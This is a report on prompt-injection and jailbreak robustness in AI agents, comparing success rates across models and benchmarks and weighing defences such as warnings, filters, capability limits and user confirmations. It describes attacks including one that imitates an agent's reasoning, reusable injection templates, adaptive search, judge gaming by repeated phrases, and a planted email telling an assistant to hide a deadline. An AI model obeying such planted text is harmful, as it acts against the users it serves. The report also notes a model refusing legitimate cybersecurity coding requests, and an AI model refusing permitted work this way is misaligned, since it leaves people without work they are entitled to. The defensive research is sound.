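Dziemian and colleagues ran the competition whose scenarios OpenAI later copied to test GPT-Red. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through text in emails, web pages and code. They could see the whole conversation before writing an injection and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Few real attackers would know that much. But they had only one turn, so they could not build on the agent's reply.

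Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had trained the Gemini 2.5 models against injections, so such training doesn't guarantee that a model will be more robust than other companies' models. Meta-SecAlign was also tested, as one of a group of models with public parameters that were generally among the less robust. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its capability does.

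The 0.5% understates how often Opus 4.5 took harmful actions, because an attack usually counted only if the agent also hid the action from the user. The reason for this requirement was that a user who saw only the final reply would then notice nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment criterion in about half of those. For Opus 4.5 that share was 23.7%, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

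A success rate of 0.5% also produces many successes when attackers persist. After about 12,000 attempts, participants had broken Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios used for the final results. If the attempts had been spread evenly and had the same chance of success in every scenario, they would have broken about 30. The model's weaknesses were therefore concentrated in certain scenarios, and an attacker who knew which ones would succeed much more often than 0.5% of the time. The number of successes against each model kept rising at a fairly steady rate, so the attackers had not run out of ideas.

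The attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a stronger model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore make it look secure. Attacks collected from strong models are more likely to reveal a general weakness.

One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The most successful strategy overall was to imitate the agent's own reasoning, a class of attack that an early GPT-Red also discovered. It succeeded 4.3% of the time, but most of the models had reasoning switched off, so this rate may not hold for agents that reason before they act.

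### Figures for recent models

The next figures, from late 2025 and early 2026, show how much depends on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong injections. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for its successor, Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.)

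| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | |
| Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | | | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, with safeguards | | | | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding setting, no added safeguards | 0% | | | 0% |

Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts in the competition, but most of those attempts came from people experimenting. The benchmark uses attacks already known to be strong and allows up to 100 of them. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, so some targets resisted every attempt. Opus 4.5 still did better than rivals such as GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for which The Decoder reports rates as high as 92%. Gemini 3 Pro had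 looked much stronger when Dziemian and colleagues replayed saved attacks on it, and only 16% succeeded.

A single figure for a model's robustness can be misleading. Attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the coding setting, but those given 200 attempts succeeded most of the time when it operated a graphical interface. Safeguards outside the model helped, but attackers still succeeded on more than half of the targets.

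Later models seem harder to hijack. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI reported that under 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, a figure that covers the model alone.

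Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injections in coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that worked, and attempts are independent, an attacker who used all 200 would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, Fable 5 is close to immune in this setting. A success rate is hard to use unless its publisher makes clear which share it measures.

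Jailbreak results can also depend on whether the tester reached the model directly or through a filter. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions, both covered by its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to approved organisations. The newest versions, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), have the same arrangement. If a harmful request in one of these fields fails on Fable, the cause may be a filter rather than the model's training.

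*Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, using four families of automated attack. The most successful, a tree search that revises its prompts, broke Opus 4.8 at least once on 11.5% of the requests (about 900), so its success rate per attempt would be lower. Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request, hardly worked on either model. A revised version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), adds Fable 5.1 and again finds that most attacks that still succeed are adaptive.

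More robust models sometimes refuse more requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 resists injections better than Sonnet 4.6 and refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably, but it also refuses legitimate requests more often in coding tests related to cybersecurity.

### Errors and gaps in the tests

The two jailbreak studies also defined success differently. In the first version, a majority of three judge models had to agree that an answer was harmful. The revised version requires four out of five, which should remove some false alarms but may also reject some real successes.

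Attackers can exploit a weak judge too. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against StruQ, it learned to repeat a phrase many times, because language models tend to continue a repeated phrase. This raised the attacker's score but revealed little about the defence, so the team checked all its reported attacks by hand. The problem is smaller in tests on agents, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file.

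People may disagree about whether a jailbreak worked even after reading the model's answers. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, already public information. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a filter that lets through harmless general information has not necessarily failed.

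A low attack success rate covers only the attacks that someone tried, so it can't rule out weaknesses to new classes of attack. Adversarial training can also leave in place hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, because the red team may never use that trigger.

Neither the competitions nor the accounts of Gemini and Atlas include attempts at model inversion, which would mean reconstructing training data from a model or a user's text from its embeddings. Google's testers did steal private data, but only data that was already in the agent's conversation. The confidentiality attacks in the 2025 competition got agents to disclose records they could look up. The best evidence on inversion of commercial systems comes from academic work such as Elaasar and Lopes's test of embedding services. The adaptive attacks on face recognisers targeted models that the researchers had trained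 themselves. A developer who trains against a simulated inversion attacker therefore has little public red-team experience to compare with.

### Protections around the model

Since training leaves some attacks working, developers add protections outside the model. One of the simplest is a warning in the prompt. Shi and colleagues put one after the untrusted text, telling Gemini not to reveal private information, and attacked the result with TAP in the calendar scenario:

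| Defence | Success rate of adaptive TAP |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 with no defence | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 with the warning | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 with the warning | 6.2% |

The combination did best, but nearly all of the protection came from the warning. The warning would be a nuisance in a real product because users sometimes want an agent to share private information, such as their passport number when dealing with an airline. A warning that allowed for such cases would probably protect users less.

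Filters are a second layer that screens what the model reads for attacks or what it writes for harm. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters for injections, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. Their search got past three of them on at least 90% of tasks and past the fourth, PIGuard, on 71%. The successful texts often looked like routine office notes, so a filter could block them only by blocking many real notes too. PIGuard already had this problem, and the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

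Fable 5's jailbreak filters pass risky requests to a different model instead of blocking them outright. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions and that the filters sometimes catch harmless requests.

Developers can't estimate the strength of two layers of defense by multiplying their failure rates. A model that resists 90% of attacks and a filter that catches 90% would together let through only 1% if they failed independently. But an attacker who sees the results can search for text that gets past both at once, and Nasr and colleagues did so even against combinations of several filters.

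Limits on what an agent can do are harder to bypass because they don't depend on recognising an attack. An agent that cannot send email cannot leak a passport number by email, however persuasive the injection. Atlas has a logged-out mode that lets the agent browse without access to the user's accounts, and OpenAI recommends it for any task that doesn't need them. OpenAI also advises users to give specific instructions, because a broad request, such as dealing with everything in an inbox, gives planted text more room to influence the agent.

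Some systems go further and make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An injection cannot add an action to a plan that is already complete, so Nasr and colleagues left such systems out of their tests because most of the attacks would have failed. However, an agent that plans this way cannot do tasks in which the next step depends on what it finds, such as replacing a pair of shoes only if they have a poor rating.

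Confirmation requests leave the agent more freedom. Atlas asks the user to confirm certain important actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. A request to approve the resignation letter would probably have stopped the attack that OpenAI described. Atlas's Watch Mode also helps keep the user aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites. Both safeguards depend on the user's attention, and people who approve dozens of routine actions a day are likely to stop reading the requests.

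The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, from an expert panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio, also favours several layers of protection. It finds that attacks on leading models have become harder but still succeed, and that combining safeguards makes a single failure less likely to lead to harm. Shi and colleagues add that each layer makes an attack take more resources and may force attackers to use methods that are easier to detect. If training forces an attacker to make hundreds of attempts instead of ten, for instance, monitoring has many more chances to detect the attack.

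Protections outside the model cannot replace training, because an attacker can misuse the powers an agent needs to be useful. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A planted message tells the assistant to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant needs no unusual permission to do this, and few users would want to confirm every email it marks as read. Unless a filter catches the planted message, the user will see the deadline only if the model ignores the instruction.
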